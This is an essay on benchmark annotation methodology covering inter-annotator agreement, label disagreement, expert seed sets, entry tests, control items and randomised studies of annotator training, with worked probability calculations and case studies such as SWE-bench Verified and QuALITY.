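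Annotators agreed less about flawed solutions than about sound ones. In physics, all three agreed on 93.4% of the published solutions with no error and 79.9% of those with one. In abductive reasoning, where the task is to find the cause of an observation, the figures were 91.1% and 71.0%. We would expect this gap, since people who agree that a solution is flawed can still disagree about where it first goes wrong. The overall figure is less clear, because Sun and colleagues report 76.4%, but their figures for the nine subfields average 80.8% when weighted by size.

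They report no kappa. The labels from before the annotators exchanged reasons would be more informative than these percentages, because they would show how well the guidelines worked on their own and what the discussion changed. If the lone dissenter nearly always gave way, the two rounds added little to a majority vote, but if the dissenter often won, they caught errors that a vote would have missed.

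### When disagreement is more than noise

Rules for combining labels assume that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is error. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested that assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They studied natural language inference, a task in which people assume one sentence is true and judge how likely a second sentence is to be true. They asked 50 crowdworkers to rate each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets on a sliding scale. After removing unreliable workers and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

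If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two statistical models to the rest, one with a single cluster and one that could have several. A single cluster was enough for most pairs, but 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and models with extra clusters generally predicted the unseen ratings better. For example, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

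Adding context didn't reduce disagreement. In a separate experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people single words, sentences or paragraphs. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. They treat this result as exploratory, because longer texts also take more effort to judge.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept the instructions brief and did not train the workers, so the study doesn't show that strict guidelines would fail to produce agreement. If a guideline stated that swatting counts as forceful, agreement would rise, but only because the project had picked one of two reasonable readings.

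Some apparent differences of opinion are also just inconsistency. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 crowdworkers labelled items that earlier annotators had disagreed on, then labelled them again two weeks later. On the inference items, they repeated their own label 72.6% of the time, while two different people agreed 58.6% of the time. The gap suggests that people differ in their judgements, but much of the disagreement would remain even if one person gave every label.

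### One argument, two correct labels

A benchmark can sometimes avoid a dispute by asking two questions instead of one. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, label each of 200 short arguments twice, once for whether people would normally accept it and once for whether it is valid in standard formal logic.

The labels differ for 120 of the arguments. "You may have cake or fruit, therefore you may have cake" sounds fine but is not valid in standard logic. The argument that you must tell the truth, and therefore must tell the truth or lie, is valid but sounds wrong. Annotators limited to one label could disagree about either argument without anyone making a mistake.

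A model's score can depend almost entirely on which label the benchmark uses. On those 120 arguments, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b matched the formal label 84% of the time and the everyday label 9% of the time. But the everyday labels are less certain, because Ozeki and colleagues assigned them by type of inference, following the literature in logic and linguistics, and did not poll people about each argument. They acknowledge that how well the labels match human judgement is an open question.

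Ozeki and colleagues also tried splitting a label when they studied how models explain their answers. Two annotators sorted written explanations into four styles: formal, everyday, mixed and undetermined. Cohen's kappa was only 0.29 for explanations from a reasoning model and 0.15 for those from a related model without reasoning training. The annotators had also recorded separately whether each explanation contained explicit logical language, appeals to everyday interpretation, or expressions of uncertainty. Deriving the style from these simpler judgements by a fixed rule raised kappa to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only to 0.19 for the other.

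With 34 explanations per model, these values are imprecise, but the pattern is plausible. Splitting a label helps when annotators notice the same features but weigh them differently, and helps much less when the text itself is vague.

### Whether to keep the spread of labels

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski think benchmarks should keep disagreement in the data and score models on how closely they predict the distribution of human judgements. James recommends reporting the distribution of labels as well as the level of agreement between annotators, and says that preserving disagreement may be better than forcing a single answer when a task is subjective.

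Other researchers want benchmarks to contain only questions with one defensible answer. This seems right for the task in *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020), where annotators judged inferences from sentences that leave an action unstated, such as "she began the book". They disagreed because some of them failed to imagine an alternative scenario, and typically only one label was correct. Keeping all their labels would have meant treating an oversight as an opinion, as it would when an annotator misses a case in a proof.

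The dispute is partly about how precisely a task should define its terms. When natural language inference was new, Annie Zaenen and colleagues called for a more precise definition of which inferences count, while Christopher Manning argued that the task should feel natural to untrained people. A precise definition leads to fewer disagreements but may test something that ordinary readers don't do.

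For most questions in mathematics and science, a single answer is the better choice, because the rules are precise and a model that reproduces common human mistakes shouldn't earn credit for them. Keeping the spread of labels is also impractical, because three labels are far too few to estimate it. If every annotator is independently 89% accurate on a question with one right answer, three of them will split two to one 29% of the time. If people are evenly divided between two answers, three annotators will split that way 75% of the time. A single two-to-one split is therefore weak evidence that a question has two good answers.

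A project also cannot rely on experts to sort differences of interpretation from mistakes. In *Consistency is Key*, two researchers classified disputed items as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward, and their agreement scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across four tasks. To drop a question, a project should have a more specific reason than a split vote, such as two readings that a checker can write down. It can keep the other disputed items in a separate group, publish each annotator's labels for them, and report models' scores with and without those items.

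## How an expert seed set is built and used to train junior annotators

A seed set is a small batch of items that experts label first. It can prevent some of the mistakes that voting and adjudication deal with only after annotators have made them. It can provide worked examples, practice with feedback, an entry test, and control items for the main work.

### Building the set

Experts start by choosing items that cover every label and include the cases people are most likely to confuse. A random sample can miss rare labels. If 5% of solutions are flawed, a random sample of 50 will contain 2.5 flawed ones on average, and about 8% of such samples will contain none. The experts therefore have to look for flawed solutions, and for sound ones that look flawed.

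Solution 4 in the ten-solution example would be a good choice for the seed set because it split the annotators. Suppose two experts label it separately and also disagree. One calls it flawed because a step divides by x − 2 without ruling out x = 2. The other calls it sound because the missing case doesn't change the answer. They discuss it and decide that such a step is always flawed, then write down the label, the step and the rule. Junior annotators can apply the rule to other solutions, which they couldn't do with the label alone.

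Labelling separately also shows how well the experts agree, which limits how much agreement they can expect from anyone else. If two experts agree on 85% of the items, a junior annotator who agrees with an expert on 85% is doing as well as an expert.

Gains in agreement from discussion may not carry over to new items. In *ReasoningShield* (2025), three experts separately labelled 50 samples of model reasoning for harmful content, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. They then discussed their differences until kappa reached 0.80. On the two datasets they labelled afterwards, kappa was 0.72 and 0.75, close to the initial 0.71. The comparison is rough, because *ReasoningShield* describes the later values as based on "final consensus labels", which would normally show no disagreement.

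The right size for a seed set depends on its purpose. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems, the researchers labelled only three model responses by hand. They reviewed samples with the annotators over several pilot rounds and used the annotators' comments to revise the instructions. Three long solutions can expose many unclear rules, but they are too few to test whether someone can judge a wide range of problems.

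### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and the text of an issue, such as a bug report, and has to write a fix. The benchmark then runs hidden tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that many of these tasks were unfair. One task is based on a report that a program ignores a setting called "copy". To pass the hidden tests, a fix must produce a warning in the exact words the developers chose in a later discussion, which the model also cannot see.

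OpenAI worked with 93 software developers experienced in Python to screen the tasks. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks by hand, "to a high degree of confidence", for onboarding tests. Every developer had to pass these tests to take part, and OpenAI gave them detailed feedback throughout onboarding. The developers weren't necessarily experts in the projects they judged, but they had time to study the code.

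In OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*, the two main questions are whether the issue is clear enough for a meaningful attempt and whether the tests would accept every reasonable solution. Developers answered each on a scale from 0 (no problem) to 3 (most severe), with a real task as an example of every level. The "copy" task is an example of a 2 for its vague description and a 3 for its tests. Developers had to explain each rating in at least 100 characters and, at the end, rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

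Three of the developers labelled each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, or about 55 tasks per developer. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings. It removed any task with a 2 or 3 on either question, along with tasks that had other major problems. This rule flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% of tasks in total.

That left about 540 tasks, from which OpenAI selected 500. It kept as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour and chose the rest at random. The best score for its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. However, a 2026 audit found that some of the remaining tests still rejected correct solutions.

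OpenAI's announcement gives no kappa, and kappa can't be calculated from the published percentages. At least one of the three developers objected to the tests in 61.1% of tasks. That would happen if all three had objected to exactly the same tasks, which would make kappa for acceptable against unacceptable tests 1, but also if each had objected to a random 27% of tasks, which would make it 0. OpenAI released its annotations, so other researchers can calculate kappa from them.

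OpenAI doesn't give the pass mark for the onboarding tests or say how many applicants failed, so it is hard to tell how much the 50 expert-labelled tasks contributed to the quality of the result.

### Worked examples and practice

*SafeTutors* (2026) describes its annotator training in more detail. The benchmark tests whether AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry harm students' learning, for instance by giving away answers. For each of the 11 kinds of risk it covers, annotators studied a clearly safe response, a clearly unsafe one and a borderline one, with an explanation of every label.

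Borderline examples in the seed set need explanations most. Clear examples convey the general meaning of a label, but a borderline response has features that support either label, so an annotator who isn't told why the experts chose one may attribute their choice to the wrong feature.

The annotators then completed a *calibration round*, a practice batch that everyone labels separately before discussing it. The batch had 30 items for the undergraduates and doctoral students and 15 for workers recruited online. Each group went over its disagreements, and the online workers did this in a shared document where a moderator replied. To continue, annotators had to match the expert labels on at least 80% of the practice items.

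A group can also practise without an expert answer key. For *GitReq* (2026), a dataset of software requirements, seven specialists labelled 200 texts together under supervision and discussed the ambiguous ones. They then labelled another 200 independently, with Fleiss' kappas of 0.62 to 0.75 depending on the category. Without a key, though, a group can't discover a misreading that everyone shares.

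For *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?*, Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) hired two doctoral students to find the passages where scientific papers propose future research. To train them, an expert with more than ten years of experience in scientific publishing labelled 20 papers from each of five fields. The researchers corrected the students' misreadings and clarified the guidelines, then tested the students on another 20 papers per field.

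On the new papers, the students found at least 95% of the research ideas on average. Using new papers was the right choice because the students could not succeed by remembering corrections. But the figure does not count false alarms, so a student who marked every sentence would have scored 100%. Kumar and colleagues also give no score from before the training, so although the result shows that the students could do much of the task, we can't tell how much they had learned.

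### What an entry test can detect

*OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry test for annotators working on a benchmark of more than 1,000 Olympiad-level science and mathematics problems, each with several images. The annotators were graduate students and subject experts who checked and corrected written solutions, most of which a language model had drafted. They first completed a tutorial with edge cases and examples of acceptable and unacceptable work, then took a 30-item test covering a range of problem types and difficulty levels. To pass, they had to match the expert labels on at least 80% of the items.

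The pass mark was therefore 24 out of 30. If an annotator gets each item right with probability $a$, independently of the others, the probability of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{m=24}^{30} \binom{30}{m} a^m (1-a)^{30-m}$$

An annotator who is 70% accurate passes about 16% of the time, and one who is 85% accurate fails about 15% of the time. One who is exactly 80% accurate passes 61% of the time. The test reliably screens out annotators who are 60% accurate, since fewer than 2% pass, but it often gives the wrong result for annotators near the pass mark.

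Shorter tests make more of these mistakes. Every row of this table has a pass mark of 80% or slightly higher.

| Items in the test | Correct answers needed | A 70% accurate annotator passes | An 85% accurate annotator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 33% | 28% |
| 10 | 8 | 38% | 18% |
| 30 | 24 | 16% | 15% |
| 100 | 80 | 2% | 7% |

To keep both kinds of mistake below 5%, a project would need about 85 items and a pass mark of 67 correct answers. Retakes weaken the test further. If candidates who fail the first 30 items can try a second 30, 29% of those who are 70% accurate will pass on one of the two attempts.

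The accuracy of the people who pass also depends on who applies. Suppose four-fifths of the applicants are 70% accurate and the rest are 85% accurate. Even with the 30-item test, 43% of those who pass will come from the less accurate group, because it is four times as large.

The mix of labels in a test also matters, because if 27 of the 30 solutions are sound, a candidate who never finds an error scores 90%. In *SafeTutors*, the undergraduates who screened student questions took a ten-item test with five well-formed questions and five defective ones, so anyone who approved everything would have scored only 50%.

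Some projects set the pass mark as a kappa value. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in online comments, admitted annotators who reached a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.65. All 14 candidates passed, with values from 0.66 to 0.81. If two labels are equally common and the expert key is perfect, kappa is $2a-1$, where $a$ is the annotator's accuracy, so a kappa of 0.65 corresponds to 82.5% accuracy. Between two equally skilled annotators, the same kappa would imply that each is about 90% accurate.

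*SIQA* (2026), a benchmark about the quality of scientific images, had its annotators give numerical ratings to 30 images. Their scores had to have a rank correlation above 0.8 with the consensus of senior annotators. This shows whether an annotator puts images in roughly the right order, but not whether they rate too strictly. Someone who rated every image exactly one point too low would still have a perfect rank correlation. If the published scores are averages, the project should also check how far each annotator's scores are from the consensus.

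#### Ambiguous questions in QuALITY's test

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) recruited online workers to check multiple-choice questions about texts of several thousand words. The workers answered each question and judged whether it had one clear answer. The entry test covered both tasks by having candidates read a passage of about 3,000 words and answer ten questions, two of which the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous.

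To pass, a candidate had to get no more than one of the clear questions wrong, recognise at least one of the two ambiguous questions, and accept at least half of the clear questions as clear. The last condition stopped people from passing the ambiguity check by objecting to every question. Of the 148 people who took the test, 45 passed.

Pang and colleagues had written or reviewed every question in the test themselves, but they later found that one of the eight supposedly clear questions was also ambiguous, and stopped counting it. A wrong answer key is especially harmful in an entry test, because candidates who notice the problem can fail as a result.

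### Control items during the main work

In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, control items made up 2% of the main workload, to catch annotators whose work had slipped since the entry test. If an annotator's agreement with the expert labels fell below the required level, the project paused their work, retrained them on the relevant ambiguous cases and tested them again. Reviewers also rechecked the affected batches and relabelled them where necessary.

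When 2% of comments are control items, a project is slow to detect a drop in an annotator's accuracy. An annotator who labels 1,000 comments will see about 20 control items. If the project intervenes when an annotator gets fewer than 16 of those 20 right, it will miss a drop in accuracy from 90% to 75% about 41% of the time. With more control items, the project would detect the problem sooner, but annotators would have less time for new work.

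Easy control items catch annotators who aren't trying, but borderline items are better for catching someone who has changed their interpretation of a label. One of QuALITY's checks used easy items because workers had only 45 seconds with a long text, and Pang and colleagues expected many honest mistakes. They included one question that a quick search could answer in every batch of ten. Workers got 83.8% of these right, compared with 48.2% of the ordinary questions.

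Senior reviewers can also recheck ordinary work. Chen and colleagues had them review a random 5% of OMIBench's newly labelled or revised items every week, without knowing who had labelled them. Annotators can't recognise these items as tests, and the sample includes the problems they face in their work. But these reviews take new expert time every week, whereas a project can give the same control item to every annotator. Chen and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.86 for their annotations without specifying which type.

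A third approach is to compare each annotator's labels with the final adjudicated labels. In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 graduate annotators and 10 reviewers to build a benchmark of errors in computer-generated mathematics questions and answers. They discarded the work of any annotator whose accuracy against the adjudicated labels fell below 90%. This comparison gives far more evidence about each annotator than a few control items can. However, if a shared mistake gets into the final labels, the annotators who made it are scored as correct.

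### Why teaching, testing and published items must be separate

An annotator who has already seen an item's label can label it correctly without understanding the rule. Suppose the pass mark on a 30-item test is 24, and 10 of the items also appeared in training. A candidate who is 70% accurate but remembers those 10 answers needs only 14 of the other 20 to pass, which raises their chance of passing from 16% to 61%.

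Control items have the same problem if a project reuses them. *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, set aside about 400 texts from its own corpus, whose labels two language experts had reviewed. The project used 100 of these texts for its entry exam and a random 100 as control items in each round, and told annotators when they got a control item wrong. If every draw came from all 400 texts, about 25 of the control items in the second round and 44 in the third would have appeared in an earlier round, so a rising score could reflect memory as much as skill.

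Training items should also stay out of the published benchmark, or at least out of its agreement figures. Suppose a project measures agreement on 200 solutions with balanced labels, and 50 of them are training examples whose labels everyone remembers. If annotators agree on 80% of the other 150, including the training examples raises observed agreement to 85% and kappa from 0.60 to 0.70, even though the annotators are no better at judging new solutions.

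Experts choose many seed items because they are borderline or rare, so a benchmark with too many of them will not reflect the mix of problems its designers intended, even if the agreement figures exclude them. If the published guidelines also use benchmark items as worked examples, a model may later train on those examples and their explanations, and so may have seen the answers before it is tested.

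*SafeTutors* drew its entry test from items it kept out of the benchmark. Pang and colleagues likewise left their control questions out of the QuALITY dataset and released them in a separate file. Using different items for each purpose requires a larger seed set. If a project has 50 items and uses 30 for the test, only 20 are left for worked examples, practice and control items combined.

### Teaching people and selecting them

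An entry test can improve a project's labels even if annotators learn nothing from it. Suppose half the applicants are 70% accurate and half are 85% accurate, for an average of 77.5%. Those who pass the 30-item test will average about 82.6%, because the test removes most of the weaker applicants. If the two labels are equally common and annotators make mistakes independently, kappa between two randomly chosen annotators would rise from about 0.30 to 0.43. A reader who saw only these two kappas could mistake the effect of selection for the effect of training.

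For *PLAWBENCH*, a benchmark of legal work, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 39 practising lawyers and doctoral candidates to write questions and reference answers. All of them had already passed China's national legal qualification exam. The 17 whose work best matched the researchers' requirements and way of reasoning became senior annotators and led the checks on the rest of the dataset.

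Choosing experts for their agreement with the researchers is a sensible way to find people who can apply a project's rules consistently. But it makes the experts' later agreement weaker evidence that the rules are right, since the researchers have passed over the people most likely to object. Shi and colleagues accept that legal questions seldom have a single correct answer, and they put sound reasoning ahead of having several people label each item. It would be useful to know whether the other 22 experts worked less carefully or took a different but defensible view of the law.

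Removing annotators during the main work is also selection. Liang and colleagues dropped annotators who fell below 90% accuracy, which probably removed many careless labels but would have raised agreement even if they had been right. Their Fleiss' kappas for whether a question or answer is correct are 0.87 and 0.88 on simpler material, and 0.72 and 0.76 on harder material. If these values exclude the dropped annotators' labels, they measure agreement only among those who stayed, not among everyone who completed the training.

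*SafeTutors* reports both pass rates and Fleiss' kappa, which few benchmarks do. Six of seven undergraduates passed the entry test, as did all three doctoral students and 24 of 33 online workers. Kappa was 0.82 for the undergraduates, 0.74 for the doctoral students and 0.69 for the online workers. The undergraduates' higher kappa doesn't show that they were better annotators, because their task was much more clear-cut. They judged whether questions were scientifically sound and realistic, while the other two groups judged whether a conversation showed a particular risk to learning.

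To separate the effect of training from the effect of dropping weaker annotators, a project can test everyone on one set of items before training and on a comparable new set afterwards, and include those who fail when calculating both averages.

### When a language model labels the rest

Some projects give the expert examples to a language model instead of a junior annotator. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to label every sentence in 1,018 records of AI models reasoning about harmful requests. Their 16 labels describe what a sentence does, such as recognising a risk, explaining away a reason to refuse, or giving harmful instructions.

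Twelve candidates first took a test that focused on easily confused labels, and the eight who scored above 60% became annotators. The test used isolated sentences, although some labels depend on context. For example, a warning that something is illegal gets one label if the model then refuses and another if it goes on to help. Candidates could therefore pass without showing that they could follow an argument through a whole record.

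The eight annotators worked in two groups of four and labelled 691 sentences from 13 records. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. The annotators and researchers then reviewed the disagreements together, refined the definitions and settled the final labels by majority vote.

Kakkar and colleagues used sentences from this set as examples in their instructions to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each sentence, the model also received the definitions, the original request and the complete reasoning record. It labelled all 56,931 sentences in the dataset for about $22. People had labelled the equivalent of 1.2% of them.

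The two kappas measure agreement between the human annotators, not how accurately the model labelled the rest. To check the model, Kakkar and colleagues compared how often each label appeared in the human and machine sets. The difference was small, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.035 bits on a scale from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no overlap). But similar proportions are weak evidence of correct labels. If the model swapped the labels of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 cautious sentences, the totals would stay the same.

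A better check compares the model's labels with human labels sentence by sentence. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding when a model can replace human annotators. For tasks with discrete labels, it also reports how often the model matches the human majority. Some of its prompts contain four randomly chosen examples with their majority labels. Four examples can't cover a scheme with 16 labels, so a project like HarmThoughts needs to choose its examples as deliberately as it would for a human annotator.

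The prompt and the check also need different examples, just as a trainee's lessons and entry test do. Sentences from one record often resemble each other, so the project should reserve whole records for the check. HarmThoughts has only 13 human-labelled records, so it could reserve few, and some of its 16 labels might barely appear in those. A reliable check would probably need more human-labelled records, including extra examples of the rare labels.

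## What studies show about training annotators

Most research on annotator training covers language data and paid online work, not reasoning benchmarks. Trained annotators usually agree more often than untrained ones, but few studies separate the effect of training from other differences between projects. The most useful experiments score annotators against known answers, because training can increase agreement without making annotators more accurate.

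### Agreement with and without training

Bayerl and Paul's *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?* (2011) combined 346 agreement percentages from 96 studies. The studies covered three tasks: deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence, transcribing speech sounds, and transcribing prosody (features such as stress and intonation). Agreement averaged 81% and ranged from 13% to 100%.

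| Annotators' training | Average agreement | Percentages | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 81% | 120 | 22 |
| None | 70% | 32 | 11 |
| Intensive | 86% | 28 | 5 |
| Light | 75% | 40 | 7 |

Bayerl and Paul counted training as intensive if it lasted at least two days or if a study used a phrase such as "well-trained annotators", and as light if it lasted a day or less. The last two rows cover fewer studies than the first because many papers reported training without giving the amount.

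Light training may do little to improve agreement. For prosody, agreement was 93% after intensive training and 83% after either light training or none. For speech sounds, it was 78% after intensive training, 67% after light training and 26% without any. However, the 26% figure is an average of only three values.

These are comparisons between studies, so the trained and untrained groups may differ in ways other than training. One difference is the task. Most of the values for trained annotators come from prosody, where agreement is generally high, and most of those for untrained annotators come from word meanings, where it is lower. (The published breakdown seems to swap "yes" and "no" for two of the tasks, which is corrected for here.) But if every value had equalled the average for its task, the gap between the groups would be about 2 points, not the observed 11.

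The purpose of each study is harder to rule out as an explanation for higher agreement. Studies that measured agreement to find out how high or low it could go often used untrained annotators, and their agreement averaged 74%. Agreement averaged 86% in studies that prepared data for automatic annotation, where researchers generally consider anything below 80% too low. A team with such a target may keep training, revising and relabelling until it meets it, in which case training is only one reason for the result.

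Raw percentages also make the benefit hard to convert to kappa. With two equally common labels, agreement of 70% and 81% corresponds to kappas of 0.40 and 0.62. If one label makes up 80% of the data, the same percentages give 0.06 and 0.41.

#### Experts and novices

Experts and novices both averaged 81% agreement. Most of the novices were students, often of linguistics, so they are closer to a benchmark's junior annotators than to anonymous online workers. The gap between the groups depended on the task. Experts agreed on word meanings 88% of the time and novices 73%, but both groups reached 87% on prosody.

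Groups that mixed experts and novices agreed less on prosody, at 78%. Experts were consistent with each other, as were novices, but the two groups apparently applied the labels differently. High agreement among junior annotators therefore doesn't show that they have learned the experts' rules. A project can check this by comparing the juniors' labels with the expert labels in a seed set.

Bayerl and Paul also point to earlier research suggesting that the effects of training fade. In a 2003 study where listeners judged the nasality of speech, experienced listeners, trained or not, were more reliable than trained but inexperienced ones. Bayerl and Paul therefore recommend measuring agreement repeatedly and retraining annotators regularly.

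### A randomised trial of training for question writers

In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial instead of comparing different projects. They randomly assigned workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to four groups. All the workers wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages, two per passage, with four options each.

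The baseline group had only the instructions and examples of good and bad questions. The justification group also had to explain the reasoning behind each question. Workers in the expert-feedback and crowd-feedback groups took a tutorial on what makes a question clear, difficult and creative, then went through three practice rounds. After each round they received their scores, a list of any questions graders had found ambiguous, and their best and worst examples.

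Three experts graded all the practice work in the expert-feedback group. In the crowd-feedback group, experts graded the tutorial and the first round, then promoted the best fifth of the workers to grade the remaining two rounds.

Of the 150 workers who completed the tutorial, only the top 60% could go on to the practice rounds, and only the top 80% advanced from each round. A fifth of the 150 reached the final round, which produced the published questions. The trial therefore measures the combined effect of training and selection.

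A separate pool of workers then answered questions from all four groups, shuffled together. About 500 questions per group received ten answers each. Nangia and colleagues built the answer key for these questions from four of the ten answers plus the question writer's own, and used the other six to estimate human performance. A "unanimous" question in the table is apparently one on which all five answers behind the key matched.

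| Group | Cost per question | Unanimous questions | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1.75 | 71% | 0.81 |
| Justification | $2.00 | 65% | 0.77 |
| Crowd feedback | $5.00 | 59% | 0.71 |
| Expert feedback | $3.76 | 58% | 0.67 |

Agreement was lowest on the questions from the writers with the most expert training. The gap between the expert-feedback and baseline groups was 12 percentage points (95% interval about 6 to 18), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same pool of annotators answered every set, so the gap comes from differences in the questions.

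#### Harder questions or worse ones

Nangia and colleagues argue that the expert-feedback questions were harder for language models but still answerable. On the unanimous questions, the majority of the six reserved answers matched the key 99.3% of the time in the expert-feedback set and 99.1% in the baseline. RoBERTa, a 2019 model, got 85.4% of the unanimous expert-feedback questions right and 92.1% of the baseline ones, so it trailed human performance by 13.9 and 7.0 points. UnifiedQA, a later system, trailed by 6.7 and 2.9 points. Both are far weaker than current models, so their scores are now useful only for comparing the sets of questions.

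The correct answers were also harder to guess without the question. Nangia and colleagues trained RoBERTa to answer from only the passage and the options, and it scored 69.9% on the baseline set and 52.0% on the expert-feedback set. The lower score is better because models shouldn't be able to pick the right option by elimination.

Some of the extra difficulty was probably ambiguity, though. Across all the questions with ten answers, human performance fell from 95.9% to 92.8%, and UnifiedQA's gap was no bigger for the expert-feedback set (3.0 points) than for the baseline (3.3). The advantage is clear for both models only after removing questions that people disagreed about. Keeping only questions with at least 80% agreement leaves 383 of the 464 sampled from the expert-feedback set, so a project would lose less than a fifth of its data.

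The training would have looked like a failure if judged by alpha alone. Agreement can fall because question writers have become more ambitious, and benchmark developers need other evidence, such as the accuracy of careful readers, to distinguish this from worse writing.

#### Who gives the feedback

The crowd-feedback group cost the most and gained less. On its unanimous questions, UnifiedQA scored only 1.4 points below people, a smaller gap than on the baseline's. Inconsistent grading is the likely reason. Experts who scored the same practice questions had an alpha of 0.65, while the promoted workers had an alpha of 0.33. With feedback that inconsistent, writers learn little about what to change, and their promotion or rejection depends partly on luck. The difficulty of the group's questions rose most between its first and second rounds, right after the only practice round that experts graded.

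Asking writers to justify their questions didn't help either. Nangia and colleagues read 100 of the justifications and found that about 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates, most of them trivial remarks that would fit any question. They say justifications might still work if a project screened out people who write them carelessly.

The cost of expert feedback per question depends on how many questions the trained writers produce. The $3.76 figure excludes the experts' time, and including it raises the cost to $4.23. Each writer who reached the final round had spent an estimated six or seven hours in training and earned about $120 for it. After that, their questions cost $1.75 each, the same as anyone else's. If the same people had written 10,000 questions instead of about 1,600, the full cost would have been roughly $2.10 per question.

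### Linguists who revise the task as it runs

Experts can also keep intervening after the main work has begun. Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, tested this on natural language inference. Crowdworkers read a text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Three groups did this for five weekly rounds, each writing about 3,500 examples per round.

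The baseline group worked without help. For the other two groups, five linguists studied the sentences after each round and looked for shortcuts. They found, for example, that "not" and "never" appeared too often in incorrect sentences, which lets a model predict the label without using the text. The linguists banned such words and offered small bonuses for optional challenges, such as avoiding the text's main words. One of these groups could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

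| Group | Krippendorff's alpha | Sentences whose label held up | Cost per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.709 | 93.7% | $0.38 |
| Linguists | 0.655 | 89.8% | $0.50 |
| Linguists and chatroom | 0.640 | 91.4% | $0.60 |

Expert involvement was associated with lower agreement and harder data, as in the trial by Nangia and colleagues. Models scored about 5 points lower on the checked examples from the linguist groups and were less successful at guessing the label from the written sentence alone. Although the data was a better test, models trained on it did no better on most outside datasets.

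Parrish and colleagues note that all three alphas meet the usual standard for "substantial" agreement. By Krippendorff's rule, however, the alphas for the two linguist groups are slightly too low to support even tentative conclusions, although those groups' data was arguably more useful for testing models. The comparison is less controlled than Nangia's because each group checked its own examples, so the alphas could reflect differences between the people as well as between the sentences.

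The chatroom had no measurable effect on the data. It nearly doubled the linguists' workload, adding 8 to 10 hours a week to the 10 to 12 they already spent. Only about half of the workers used it, and the number of active users fell from 23 in the first round to 16 in the fourth. This is weak evidence against conversation in general, because a small team of doctoral students discussing proofs has more to talk about and more reason to take part.

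### Feedback from known answers

Nangia's and Parrish's experiments trained people to write items. Three other experiments tested the effect of training people to label items, which is closer to the purpose of a seed set. They scored workers against known answers, but none used reasoning benchmarks or reported a kappa.

#### The mix of labels in training examples

In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) asked online workers whether products matched a shopper's search. For example, an iPhone case is related to a search for "iphone" but doesn't match it, because the shopper most likely wants the phone. Workers first completed 20 practice items with feedback, then saw five more mixed in with every 20 ordinary items. If they got a practice item wrong, they saw the right answer and the reason for it.

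Le and colleagues randomly split workers into five groups and varied the share of practice items whose correct label was "not matching", from 8% to 84%. In the test items, that share was 82.7%. Workers' average accuracy rose from 69% to 79% as the practice share approached the test share. But answering "not matching" every time would have scored 82.7%, higher than the average worker in every group.

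Majority votes ranked the groups differently. They were most accurate, at 87.7%, in the group whose practice items were split almost evenly between "matching" and "not matching", and reached 85% in the group whose practice items resembled the real data. Le and colleagues think that workers who see one answer repeatedly come to expect it and miss the exceptions. If all the workers share that expectation, they miss the same exceptions, so a majority vote cannot correct their errors.

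The explanation is plausible and fits what happens to votes when annotators make the same mistakes, but the evidence is limited. The percentages suggest a test set of 600 items, so the even mix won by 16 items. Only 17 to 37 workers per group passed the training. For a benchmark in which flawed solutions are rare, the experiment still gives a reason to include plenty of them in the seed set and to judge trainees by how many flaws they find as well as their overall accuracy.

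#### Reading an expert's solution

*Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) used a task closer to multi-step reasoning. Workers had to answer questions that typically take several web searches and write down each step. Between 362 and 397 people started in each of five groups. Every group except an untrained control group began with two training questions, then moved on to five new ones.

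| Training | Accuracy on new questions | Average pay for training | Workers who finished a new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | none | 53% |
| Solve two questions | 54% | $2.43 | 25% |
| Solve two questions, then see an expert's solutions | 51% | $2.44 | 26% |
| Check two other workers' solutions | 55% | $1.00 | 44% |
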